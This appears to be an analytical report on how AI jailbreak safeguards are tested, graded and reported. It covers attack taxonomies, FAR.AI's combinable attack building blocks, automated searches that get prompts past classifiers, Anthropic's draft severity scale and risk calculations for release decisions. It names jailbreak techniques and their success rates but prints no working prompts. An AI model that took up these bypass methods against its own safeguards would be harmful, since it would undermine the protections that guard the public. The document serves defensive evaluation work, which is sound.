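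*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreaks reduce performance less as models improve, so readers have less reason to discount attack success rates for today's models than the earlier result suggests. The team, from Anthropic, tested Claude models under 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it had the most time to think. Even jailbroken, Opus 4.6 scored higher on every test than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

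The two studies are compatible. Many jailbreaks disguise a request in a code that the model has to decipher before answering, and stronger models do this more easily. Nikolić and colleagues tested older models, and even with those, some jailbreaks barely reduced performance. Zhu and colleagues also tested an automated attack that searches for text to confuse the classifiers. It got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's classifiers and reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. The AI Security Institute also found that jailbroken systems answer about as accurately as unguarded ones.

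The loss persists on harder work. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test in which a version of Opus 4.6 carried out a longer task, the loss from jailbreaks averaged 40%. Small losses can compound over many steps. If a jailbreak made each step of a task 7.7% less likely to succeed, a ten-step task would be about 55% less likely to succeed.

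Zhu and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, used harmless questions, and included many jailbreaks that current classifiers would stop. Their results are still a reason not to assume that a jailbroken model gives poor answers. Timm and colleagues cite them on this point, though FAR.AI's own leaderboard doesn't yet check whether answers are accurate.

### One technique, blocked over 99% of the time

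The classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon's report on Fable 5 blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic didn't say in the announcement how many cases it tested, or whether a case was an attempt or a request. It did say that in the remaining cases, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. If so, an attacker who tried 100 times wouldn't have a 63% chance of getting something dangerous, because the attempts that got past the classifier would yield only harmless material.

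The figure is good evidence that the repair worked against the reported technique. It doesn't mean that the classifier stops 99% of jailbreaks, or 99% of attempts by someone who knows about the repair and would therefore change the technique or try another.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show how much these rates can differ. One of their safeguards, a filter that looks for improbable strings of text, blocked all 100 prompts that ended in a machine-generated string and none of the 100 that attackers had written in fluent sentences. A developer could truthfully advertise that filter as 100% effective against the first attack. Their best safeguard, a separate AI model that classifies prompts and answers, limited the strongest attack to a 3% success rate. A different attacker, an AI model that rewrote its own prompts, succeeded 19% of the time against the same safeguard with one-thirtieth of the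 search budget.

Anthropic could measure how often adaptive attackers succeed by giving skilled testers the new classifier and a fixed number of tries, letting them use any technique, and reporting the share of harmful requests they got answered. That rate would probably be higher than 1%, and it would be a better guide to the next attack. The 99% figure would still be useful alongside it, because a developer needs to know whether an old weakness has returned.

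### Harmless requests blocked by mistake

A developer can lower a system's attack success rate by blocking more requests, and a system that refuses everything has a rate of zero. A reader therefore can't tell a better safeguard from a stricter setting without also knowing how many harmless requests the system blocks. Suppose two classifiers each have an attack success rate of 1%, but one blocks 0.1% of harmless requests and the other blocks 10%. The first is much better at distinguishing attacks from harmless requests.

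Anthropic's 2025 paper on Constitutional Classifiers reported both rates. When the company gave the 99% figure for Fable 5, it acknowledged that the repair also led to more mistaken blocks but didn't say how many more.

The rate of mistaken blocks depends on the sample as much as the attack success rate does. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards and set each of the four with adjustable thresholds to block 1% of ordinary instructions. With all seven running together, the system wrongly refused 83% of harmless test prompts, though a calculation based on the individual safeguards had predicted 60%. Fable 5's rate also depended heavily on the task. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, independent evaluators couldn't fully test the model in June because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, Opus 4.8 took over every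 time.

Mistaken blocks also make real attacks harder to spot. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a classifier blocks 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests. Staff who review the blocked traffic would look through about 100 harmless requests for every attack they find.

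## How should known kinds of bypass be described and graded?

Testers can show a developer what to repair by sorting the successful attacks into bypass classes, which are families of jailbreaks that exploit the same kind of weakness. A developer can't work this out from an attack success rate of 5% alone. If most successes came from role-play, the developer can train the safeguard against role-play, and a customer can ask six months later whether that worked.

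A list of the classes of bypass tested also shows what testers left out. A good record against encoded requests is no evidence about attacks spread over a long conversation, and a reader who sees only an average can't tell whether testers tried such attacks.

Classes of bypass go out of date more slowly than individual prompts. Timm and colleagues, who assembled FAR.AI's collection of techniques, adapted most of them because developers patch the exact wording of popular attacks. They expected the underlying mechanisms to keep working with different wording. So a developer that blocks one circulating prompt may not have blocked the rest of its class.

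### Two public taxonomies

MLCommons (2026) released its taxonomy in February and used it to choose the attacks for its October benchmark. The taxonomy groups attacks into four families, divided into eight categories and 17 mechanisms. The categories include role-play and templates, wrappers and schemas (which put a request inside a structured format), and content framing and deception. Fixed rules assign each attack to a single place in the taxonomy, so two testers should classify the same attack the same way.

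Maple and colleagues explain that MLCommons keeps the method of attack separate from the harm the attacker wants to cause. Pairing the 17 attack mechanisms with the benchmark's 11 hazard categories gives a grid of 187 cells, and a safeguard could be weak in any of them and strong in the rest.

The October benchmark covered only part of this grid. The team left one of the twelve attacks, which belonged to content framing and deception, out of its analysis. If each of the other eleven uses one mechanism, at least six of the 17 mechanisms have no published result. The overall success rate doesn't show this gap. MLCommons lists attacks for every branch of the taxonomy among its priorities.

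FAR.AI sorts the parts of attacks instead of whole attacks. Its 67 building blocks play four roles.

| Role | Building blocks | What the block does |
|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the harmful request, for example inside a story |
| Augmentation | 21 | Adds context or pressure, such as a false claim of authority |
| Transform | 17 | Changes the form of the content, for example by translation |
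| Follow-up | 6 | Sends a fixed message after the model's first answer |

A tester can combine one core strategy with any set of augmentations and at most one transform. That allows about 870 million combinations (23 × 2²¹ × 18) before the team rules out those that make no sense. Many would be hard to place in a single MLCommons category, because one attack can use role-play, translation and false authority at once.

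The MLCommons taxonomy is better for tracking a weakness over time, since it counts each attack once and its categories should stay fairly stable. FAR.AI's is better for finding which part of an attack makes it succeed. If variants that contain a certain block succeed 12% of the time and variants without it succeed 4% of the time, the developer has a good idea of where to start. Timm and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that their expert had concentrated on a small set of blocks, each of which raised the success rate. Many of the blocks in the random search made little difference or even lowered it. Some blocks worked well across models and others only against particular ones, so a list of weaknesses in one model may not fully apply to the next.

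FAR.AI also records where each block enters the conversation, such as the system prompt, earlier messages or tool output. Public reports should include this because it affects who can use the attack. Someone typing into a chat app usually can't rewrite its system prompt or invent earlier messages, but a programmer with direct access to the model often can.

The MLCommons test sent only single text messages, so its results don't cover long conversations, images or agents that use tools. The FAR.AI test included some images and fixed follow-ups. AISI's experts broke GPT-5.6 by adapting their attacks to its responses, which neither test allowed. A clean record on either test therefore doesn't show that a model can resist the approach that has worked best for specialists.

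### Saying what a safeguard is not for

An answer counts as a bypass only if the developer intended the safeguard to prevent it. In early July 2026, Anthropic published long lists of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block. The table gives a few examples from each of the four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
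| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until it can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, reverse-engineering malware | Allow, and treat blocks as probable false positives |

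Anthropic also listed activities outside the scope of these classifiers, including scams without malware, cheating in games, web scraping and theft from cryptocurrency wallets. Separate classifiers block some of these, and the company doesn't consider others harmful. Anthropic doesn't try to stop Claude from revealing its system prompt, which the company publishes anyway.

Such lists make arguments about jailbreaks easier to settle. Without them, a hacker can present a scam email as proof that the cyber safeguards failed, and a developer can dismiss a real jailbreak by deciding afterwards that it never meant to block the answer. Testers can also draw harmful requests from the top two rows and harmless ones from the bottom row, and so measure success rates and false positive rates using definitions the developer has already accepted.

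Some of the lines are hard to apply. Anthropic treats reverse-engineering malware as benign and debugging malware as prohibited, but an analyst who repairs a damaged sample to study it is arguably doing both. Professional penetration testers differ from criminals in having the system owner's permission, but a classifier can't reliably tell that from the text of a request, so Anthropic blocks both groups. It admits that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as evading detection.

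The lists describe what Anthropic wants the classifiers to do but don't show how well they do it. The "large fraction" of low-risk requests that the classifiers block could be 30% or 80%. Anthropic also warns that the classifiers may change. A measured block rate for each category, with the date of the test, would give outsiders a claim they could check.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Jailbreaks within a safeguard's scope can still differ widely in the harm they make possible. In the same July post, Anthropic set out a draft severity scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). According to Quartz (2026), other members of its Glasswing cybersecurity partnership are working on it alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 ("None" or "Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"), with low, medium and high severity in between. Anthropic intends each level to be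 several times more serious than the one below.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing new | Expert-level output with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of task |
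| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Needs great skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain depends on how much hacking skill a technique provides, and ease of weaponisation on how much skill with language models an attacker needs to use it. A technique scores high on gain and low on ease if it produces exploits that would impress a professional hacker but only an experienced jailbreaker can operate it. Unreliable output lowers the gain, because an attacker who has to pick the one working answer out of 20 still needs hacking expertise.

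Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and a harmless database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

Adding scores makes sense if each point multiplies the risk by a fixed factor, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities. If each extra point triples the risk, for example, two extra points make a jailbreak nine times as dangerous, whichever axes they come from. This fits Anthropic's description of the levels as exponential.

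However, adding the scores would overrate a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new, because a public, easy and broad technique would still get points on three axes. Anthropic therefore added a rule that a jailbreak with zero capability gain is CJS-0, whatever its other qualities.

Under another rule, assessors may raise the calculated level if they think the total understates the danger, but may never lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising a level include a single output that is dangerous enough by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to patch, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with other known ones. The rule prevents a developer from arguing an embarrassing result down after the calculation, but the developer can still choose low scores for the axes beforehand.

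Keeping a jailbreak secret lowers its grade. Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4, and AISI finds a jailbreak that scores 4 for gain, 4 for breadth and 3 for ease. While AISI keeps it confidential, it scores 0 for discoverability, for a total of 11. If someone leaks it, discoverability rises to 4 and the total to 15, although the safeguard is as weak as before. Depending on where the top level starts, a developer could truthfully report no critical jailbreaks while government testers have a universal one. This is a reason to read the Fable 5.1 card's claim carefully, if "critical" there means CJS-4.

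### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. It became public in December 2021. Suppose someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find this flaw.

Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have given attackers something extremely valuable. If the technique worked only on that flaw, it would score 0 for breadth, which would hold down the total. But Anthropic lists a new critical flaw in widely deployed software as one reason to raise a level, so the assessors could correct for the low breadth score.

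Today every scanner detects Log4Shell. The capability gain is zero, scoring stops, and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

The model and the safeguard behave the same way in both years, and only the attacker's alternatives have changed. A CJS level is therefore an estimate of harm and a poor measure of a safeguard's strength. If a developer's worst jailbreak falls from CJS-3 to CJS-1 over a year, its safeguards may have improved, or its rivals may have released more capable models.

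Because a jailbreak's grade depends on what rival models can do, if an open-weight model caught up with Fable 5 at hacking, jailbreaks of Fable that unlock only the tasks both can do would immediately drop to CJS-0. A hosted rival with weak safeguards might have the same effect. Grok 4.5 was cheap to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests, so an assessor would have to decide whether it counts as one of the attacker's existing tools. If it does, its weak safeguards would make jailbreaks of other companies' models look less severe.

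The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading AI developers support, warned in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that judging each model by the risk it adds to what already exists may lead to "risk creep", where each release can add only a little danger while the total keeps growing. A fixed baseline avoids this, but it can handicap a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards.

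A fixed baseline also becomes outdated in cybersecurity. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that today's advanced capability may become ordinary defensive practice. Assessors who kept the tools of 2021 as their baseline would still rate the discovery of Log4Shell as an emergency. Developers could publish two levels, one measured against current tools and one against the tools available on a fixed date, and name the tools they used. If only the first level fell, readers would know that the baseline had moved.

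### What CVSS got wrong

Anthropic's level names match those of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard way to rate software flaws. Security practitioners soon compared the two, for example in Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026). CVSS assessors rate how an attacker reaches a system, how difficult the attack is, whether it needs an account or a victim's help, and how much damage it does. A formula turns these ratings into a score from 0 to 10.

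Log4Shell received a CVSS score of 10.0 in 2021 and still has it. This is reasonable, because an unpatched server is as exposed now as it was then. CVSS rates the flaw, whereas CJS rates what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities. In CVSS 3.1, assessors can reduce a score when a patch exists or when no working exploit does, while CJS assessors can only raise a level.

Critics have long objected to the arithmetic. For flaws that let an attacker reach beyond the vulnerable component, version 3.1 calculates impact as

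7.52 × (I − 0.029) − 3.25 × (I − 0.02)¹⁵,

where I combines the ratings for damage. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Improving CVSS*, complained that the designers had never properly justified the formula, and that it treats ordered labels such as "low" and "high" as if they were measurements. Version 4.0, released in 2023, dropped this formula and relied on experts' rankings of groups of flaws.

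CJS has simpler arithmetic but a similar weakness, since nobody has shown that a point of breadth matters as much as a point of discoverability. Anthropic and its partners could test this by asking independent experts to rank 50 past jailbreaks by danger, then checking whether ranking them by CJS total gives roughly the same order.

CVSS users also disagree with one another and change their own ratings. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 users, and 68% of the 59 who took a follow-up survey gave the same flaws different severity ratings the second time. CJS assessors may well be less consistent, because judging how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools is harder than judging whether an attack needs a password.

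Critics also complain that companies treat CVSS as a measure of risk, although attackers may never use a severe flaw. Attackers are known to have used only about one in twenty published flaws. Security researchers responded with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. An equivalent for jailbreaks would need records of real misuse, and AI developers hold most of those.

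CVSS users normally publish the individual ratings along with the score, so anyone can see where it came from and recalculate it. Anyone publishing a CJS grade should likewise include the four axis scores, because "CJS-2" alone could describe either a secret technique that helps experts or a public one that helps only beginners.

### Who assigns the grade

Anthropic wrote the draft and reviews the jailbreaks of its own model that researchers submit through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. It has obvious reasons to prefer low grades. Capability gain is the axis most open to dispute, because it depends on which rival tools the assessor chooses for comparison. Anthropic rated Amazon's finding as minor based on such a comparison, which it made while its own product was off the market.

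FAR.AI's chief executive, Gleave, and his co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but contest their severity, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. They also criticise bounty programmes that grade submissions against criteria researchers can't see. A public scale would at least help with the hidden criteria, because a researcher could publish her own four scores and the developer would have to say which one it disputes.

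The scale may be spreading beyond Anthropic. On November 10, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. Its criteria include capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that the Forum's members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of the six were already working on CJS, so the Forum probably drew on that draft. Agreement among these companies would make their grades easier to compare but not independent, because every member has its own models to grade.

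### Harms other than hacking

CJS covers only cyber misuse, so a jailbreak that unlocks help with a biological weapon has no CJS level. Anthropic couldn't reuse the axes unchanged, because breadth matters a lot to a hacker who wants to attack many targets, but a single correct answer might be enough for someone who is missing one step in making a weapon. The Log4Shell reasoning also transfers badly, because defenders can patch a software flaw once it becomes public, but publishing dangerous biological knowledge doesn't make anyone immune.

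0DIN, a bug bounty programme for generative AI that Mozilla started, uses a broader scale that scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases the score on how many models and vendors a technique affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the output is. To judge danger, 0DIN checks answers against a list of expected content for each subject, including biological weapons, and accepts a bounty submission on that subject if the answers score 70% or more.

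Counting the vendors whose models a technique works on helps show how hard it is to contain, which CJS breadth leaves out. If a technique works on five companies' models, all five have to patch it, and an attacker can use the model of whichever company is slowest to do so. But an answer can get credit on 0DIN's checklist for mentioning the right things even if it wouldn't work, and the checklist doesn't measure how much the answer adds to what an attacker could find elsewhere. In biology, measuring that would require specialists who can judge whether the answer is correct and how hard it would have been to get without the model.

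## How do these measurements bear on the risk of misuse?

A safeguard that takes seven hours of expert work, or $300 in automated attempts, to break might stop a teenager who wants malware for a prank and gives up after an evening. It would barely delay someone who has set aside six months and $30,000 to make a weapon. To judge whether a safeguard is strong enough, a reader needs to know which attackers the developer is worried about, how much help those attackers need from the model and how long they keep trying.

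Which measurement matters more depends on what an attacker wants to do. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), AISI needed hours to develop a jailbreak for single-turn conversations with Fable 5 and days to extend it to agentic work. The single-turn figure matters more for an attacker who needs one answer, and the agentic figure matters more for one who wants the model to carry out a hacking campaign.

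### What developers should state before testing

AISI set out a procedure for such judgements in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* (2025). It has five steps:

1. **State the requirements.** The developer turns each rule for users into a requirement for its safeguards. "Users may not carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from doing so". The developer should also name the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it is making.
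2. **Plan the safeguards.** The developer lists the system, access and maintenance safeguards that the released product will have. Security against theft of the model itself is outside the procedure.
3. **Document the evidence.** This can include red-teaming of the whole system or of single components, tests on existing sets of prompts, and automated attacks. Outsiders should either gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer gathered.
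4. **Plan regular reassessment.** A safeguard that was strong enough at release may not stay that way as new jailbreaks appear.
5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.** The developer writes a justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to.

The first two steps come before any testing, which makes it harder to adjust the goal to fit the result. The AI Security Institute also published a template that turns the principles into questions for developers to answer. It hopes the template will standardise how developers present their results, both internally and to outside evaluators.

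The procedure doesn't specify how strong safeguards must be. A requirement that they "must prevent" cyberattacks allows no failures, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so a developer has to decide how much failure it will accept. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses which measurements developers should use and what thresholds they should set for a given level of risk. It presents a worked example of a safety case as one possible answer.

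### From attacker hours to expected harm

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer worried about novices causing large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Even the $14,200 lower bound that Timm and colleagues gave for the strongest models is within that budget.

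The developer asks specialists to write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get the requests answered, in any order, and graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). The results are plotted as a curve for each red-teamer, showing requests answered against hours spent. The red-teamers should be more skilled than the novices and have at least the same resources, so that the curves underestimate the time a real attacker would need. They earn bonuses for succeeding and own no shares in the developer.

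When the developer would have banned a tester, it tells them and adds time to their score instead, because constant bans would leave testers little time to search for jailbreaks. A separate team measures how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't try.

The developer then estimates the expected harm per year:

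R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here, a is the number of serious attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who works for time t. Clymer and colleagues count an attempt as serious only if the attacker spends more than two weeks on it.

Safeguards affect the result by slowing attackers down. Suppose a novice with an unguarded assistant would reach some point in the project after 10 weeks. If getting the necessary answers past the safeguards takes three weeks, the novice reaches that point after 13. Some attackers will have given up by then. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant. The difference is the risk that the release adds, and the developer releases the assistant only if that added risk is below a threshold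 set in advance.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 100 people a year start a harmful project, working 40 hours a week, and half of those remaining give up every four weeks. Anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of success, and each success does $100 million of damage. The project takes 40 weeks without an AI assistant and 20 weeks with an unguarded one. Using the assistant requires getting answers to 80 harmful requests, and red-teamers needed four hours to get each one past the safeguards. The safeguards therefore add 320 hours, or eight weeks.

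| Situation | Weeks needed | Attackers who last that long | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 40 | 0.1 | $1.0 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 3.1 | $31.3 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 28 | 0.8 | $7.8 million |

The safeguarded assistant adds about $6.8 million a year to the harm that would happen anyway. Without safeguards, it would add about $30.3 million. If the developer had set its threshold at $10 million, it could release the safeguarded assistant.

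The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Harm added per year |
|---|---|
| None | $6.8 million |
| Twice as many attempts, twice the chance of success or twice the damage | $13.7 million |
| Evading the safeguards takes four weeks instead of eight | $14.6 million |
| Half the attackers give up every eight weeks instead of every four | $57.1 million |

Attackers' persistence affects the estimated harm most because its effect compounds each week. Attackers who are less likely to quit in any one week are far more likely to still be working after 28 weeks. If half gave up every two weeks, the added harm would fall to about $60,000, so a fourfold difference in persistence changes the result by a factor of more than 900. Red-teaming can't measure persistence, because testers are paid to continue and have no reason to fear the police.

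If someone instead finds a universal jailbreak in seven hours and it works on all 80 requests, the delay falls from eight weeks to less than one working day, and the assistant adds $29.3 million a year, almost as much as with no safeguards. Seven hours is a large improvement on ten minutes, but both are short compared with a 20-week project. A safeguard that takes seven hours to break does little against these attackers unless the jailbreak stops working before they finish the project.

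### Why repair speed matters

Suppose the developer repairs its safeguards every week and blocks the attacker's current jailbreak each time. The attacker then spends seven working hours finding a new one before the project can continue, which leaves 33 productive hours in a 40-hour week.

| How often the developer repairs | Length of the project | Harm added per year |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20.2 weeks | $29.3 million |
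| Once a week | 24.2 weeks | $14.0 million |
| Twice a week | 30.8 weeks | $3.9 million |

A safeguard that takes attackers seven hours to jailbreak fails the $10 million threshold if the developer fixes jailbreaks weekly, but passes if the developer fixes them twice a week. A report of attacker time is therefore incomplete without the time the developer takes to notice and fix a jailbreak.

The benefit of fast repairs depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the next jailbreak takes as long to find as the last, but attackers learn and some patches leave similar weaknesses open. The second is that the attacker needs help throughout the project. An attacker who could ask all 80 questions in the first afternoon would no longer need the jailbreak by the time the developer blocked it.

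Clymer and colleagues test repairs by making several variations of each jailbreak that red-teamers find and giving those variations to different testers to see how well patching works. Their hypothetical developer also keeps measuring after release, because many more people can then search for jailbreaks and share them. Its red team can look for jailbreaks on social media and buy them on black markets, as a novice could. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen its safeguards or restrict access.

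To check whether a month is quick enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. Risk took three months to cross the threshold because attackers still had work to do after getting the model's help. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract new attackers, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak is in the news. Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily and warn that it would be far too slow for harms that take only a few days.

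### What developers have published about detection and repair

Developers publish much less about repair times than about attacks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) repeats the company's earlier prediction that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons would be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

Predicting the share of days on which a jailbreak is available partly requires predicting how quickly the developer will fix each one. That share is roughly the number of jailbreaks that appear per day multiplied by the number of days each one lasts. If one appears every 30 days, the developer has to remove it within three days to keep the share to one in ten, or within six to keep it to one in five.

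Anthropic reported that it was aware of no publicly known universal jailbreaks since it introduced the upgraded classifiers in May 2025. However, its bug bounty and outside testers did find jailbreaks, and it had fixed all but the most recent one. The fixes took longer than the company had hoped, but it didn't say how many days.

Dates reported elsewhere give a rough idea of repair time. By July 1, 2026, about three weeks after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic had a classifier ready for the technique that Amazon reported. OpenAI took at most 18 days to fix the weakness that SecureBio reported in GPT-6.2 Astra, and did so before releasing the model. These periods probably included other work, so they are upper limits on repair time. But if a public jailbreak normally lasted three weeks, a new one could appear only about once every 15 weeks without exceeding Anthropic's one-in-five limit.

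A developer also has to learn that a jailbreak exists. In 2025, Anthropic planned to search past conversations for jailbreaks in use, which could also have shown how often attackers discover them. By February 2026, it had given this work less priority because the results weren't actionable enough. It was relying partly on contractors who monitor criminal forums and on a bounty of up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak. The bounty program attracted more than 100 active participants a month. The maximum bounty is more than a novice with $30,000 could pay, so someone who finds a jailbreak has a financial reason to sell it to Anthropic, unless several buyers will pay for the same one.

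Anthropic later found a gap that no jailbreak test would have revealed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company's February assessment had overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers, where the biological filters weren't running. Anthropic raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". The safety case by Clymer and colleagues holds only if the tested safeguards are no stronger than the ones users encounter. That condition failed on these platforms, so even perfect measurements of the filters would have led to a wrong estimate of the risk.

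A few contractors had also used a flaw on the same platforms to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The company contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it from an outside tip, but by then the route had been open for several weeks. A developer that reported only its response time would have left out the weeks in which people could exploit the flaw.

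### How much of the estimate is guesswork?

Attackers don't publish their numbers or how often they fail, and victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes people the company caught misusing its models between December 2025 and August 2026. Such cases show how attackers work, but a rise in the number of people caught could result from more misuse or better detection.

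Expert opinion doesn't fill the gap very well. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of cyberattack. Their models multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage, and assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI. For ransomware attacks on smaller companies, nine cybersecurity specialists estimated how AI would change each number, discussed their reasons and then estimated again.

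The specialists disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may partly be because quantities, unlike probabilities, aren't capped at 100%. Murray and colleagues also asked AI models to act as experts. The models' estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the specialists' on average, but some of their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the two groups' results for the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

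Experience can't settle such disagreements when the harm is rare. By the rule of three, three years without a catastrophe only show, with 95% confidence, that catastrophes happen less than about once a year on average. Showing that they happen less than once a century would take about 300 years without one, and the models, safeguards and attackers would have to stay the same throughout.

Developers can allow for uncertainty by choosing pessimistic values, but the effects of those choices multiply. In the invented example, doubling the attempts, the chance of success and the damage raises the added harm from $6.8 million to about $55 million. The assistant would then fail the threshold badly, although no single change was extreme. Clymer and colleagues warn that overcautious evaluations can end up "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

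The structure of the calculation may also be wrong. It assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, but a more helpful assistant might lead more people to try. It compares the release with a world in which the attacker has no assistant, but a real attacker may switch to another company's weaker model. One developer's estimate therefore can't show how much its safeguards reduce misuse overall. The calculation also works poorly for harms that need only a few answers, as the authors acknowledge.

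### Why stating the assumptions helps anyway

A developer that releases a model because its safeguards seem "robust enough" has made unstated assumptions about how many attackers there are and how soon they give up. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. Murray and colleagues argue that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, which is much harder with a label like "low risk".

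Anthropic's February report shows how this can work without a full calculation. The company assumed that a non-expert making a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about jailbreaks that keep working. It admitted that it couldn't be confident in this assumption, because someone might get a detailed plan in one session and need no more help. In that case, it said, it would have less confidence in its safeguards. A biologist who thinks one session would be enough can challenge the assumption.

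Comparisons between safeguards also depend less on guesswork than estimates of total harm do. In the invented example, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage multiply every result equally, so they cancel out when a developer compares two safeguards. Repairing jailbreaks twice a week instead of weekly reduces the added harm by about 72% whether there are ten attackers or 10,000. A developer can therefore choose between safeguards without knowing how many attackers there are, although the size of the reduction still depends on how persistent attackers are.

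The decision to release depends on all of these numbers. A developer can make its uncertainty clearer by reporting how far an assumption would have to change to reverse that decision. In the example, the original safeguards pass if half the remaining attackers give up every four weeks, but fail if that takes more than about 4.4 weeks. Nobody knows attackers' persistence that precisely, so the evidence can't distinguish a pass from a failure, even though "$6.8 million against a limit of $10 million" looks like a comfortable pass.

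## Would detailed reporting help attackers?

In July 2026, FAR.AI's leaderboard showed which of four leading AI models was cheapest to break, and in which domains. In October, MLCommons reported which classes of attack worked best on average against eight other systems. Neither group published a working jailbreak, but an attacker could use such reports together to narrow a search across many models, subjects and techniques to a few promising combinations.

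Nobody can take such information back once it is public. Maple and colleagues therefore treated every decision about what to release from the MLCommons benchmark as irreversible, and judged each one by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm.

### What a ranking saves an attacker

How much a published ranking helps an attacker depends on what it would cost to get the same information another way. FAR.AI spent an average of $58 for each universal jailbreak it found in Grok 4.5. Suppose an attacker has the same tools but no ranking, and that testing an attack costs the same on every model. They could send each attack to all four models and stop at the first success. This would cost at most about $232 on average, so the ranking would save them no more than about $174.

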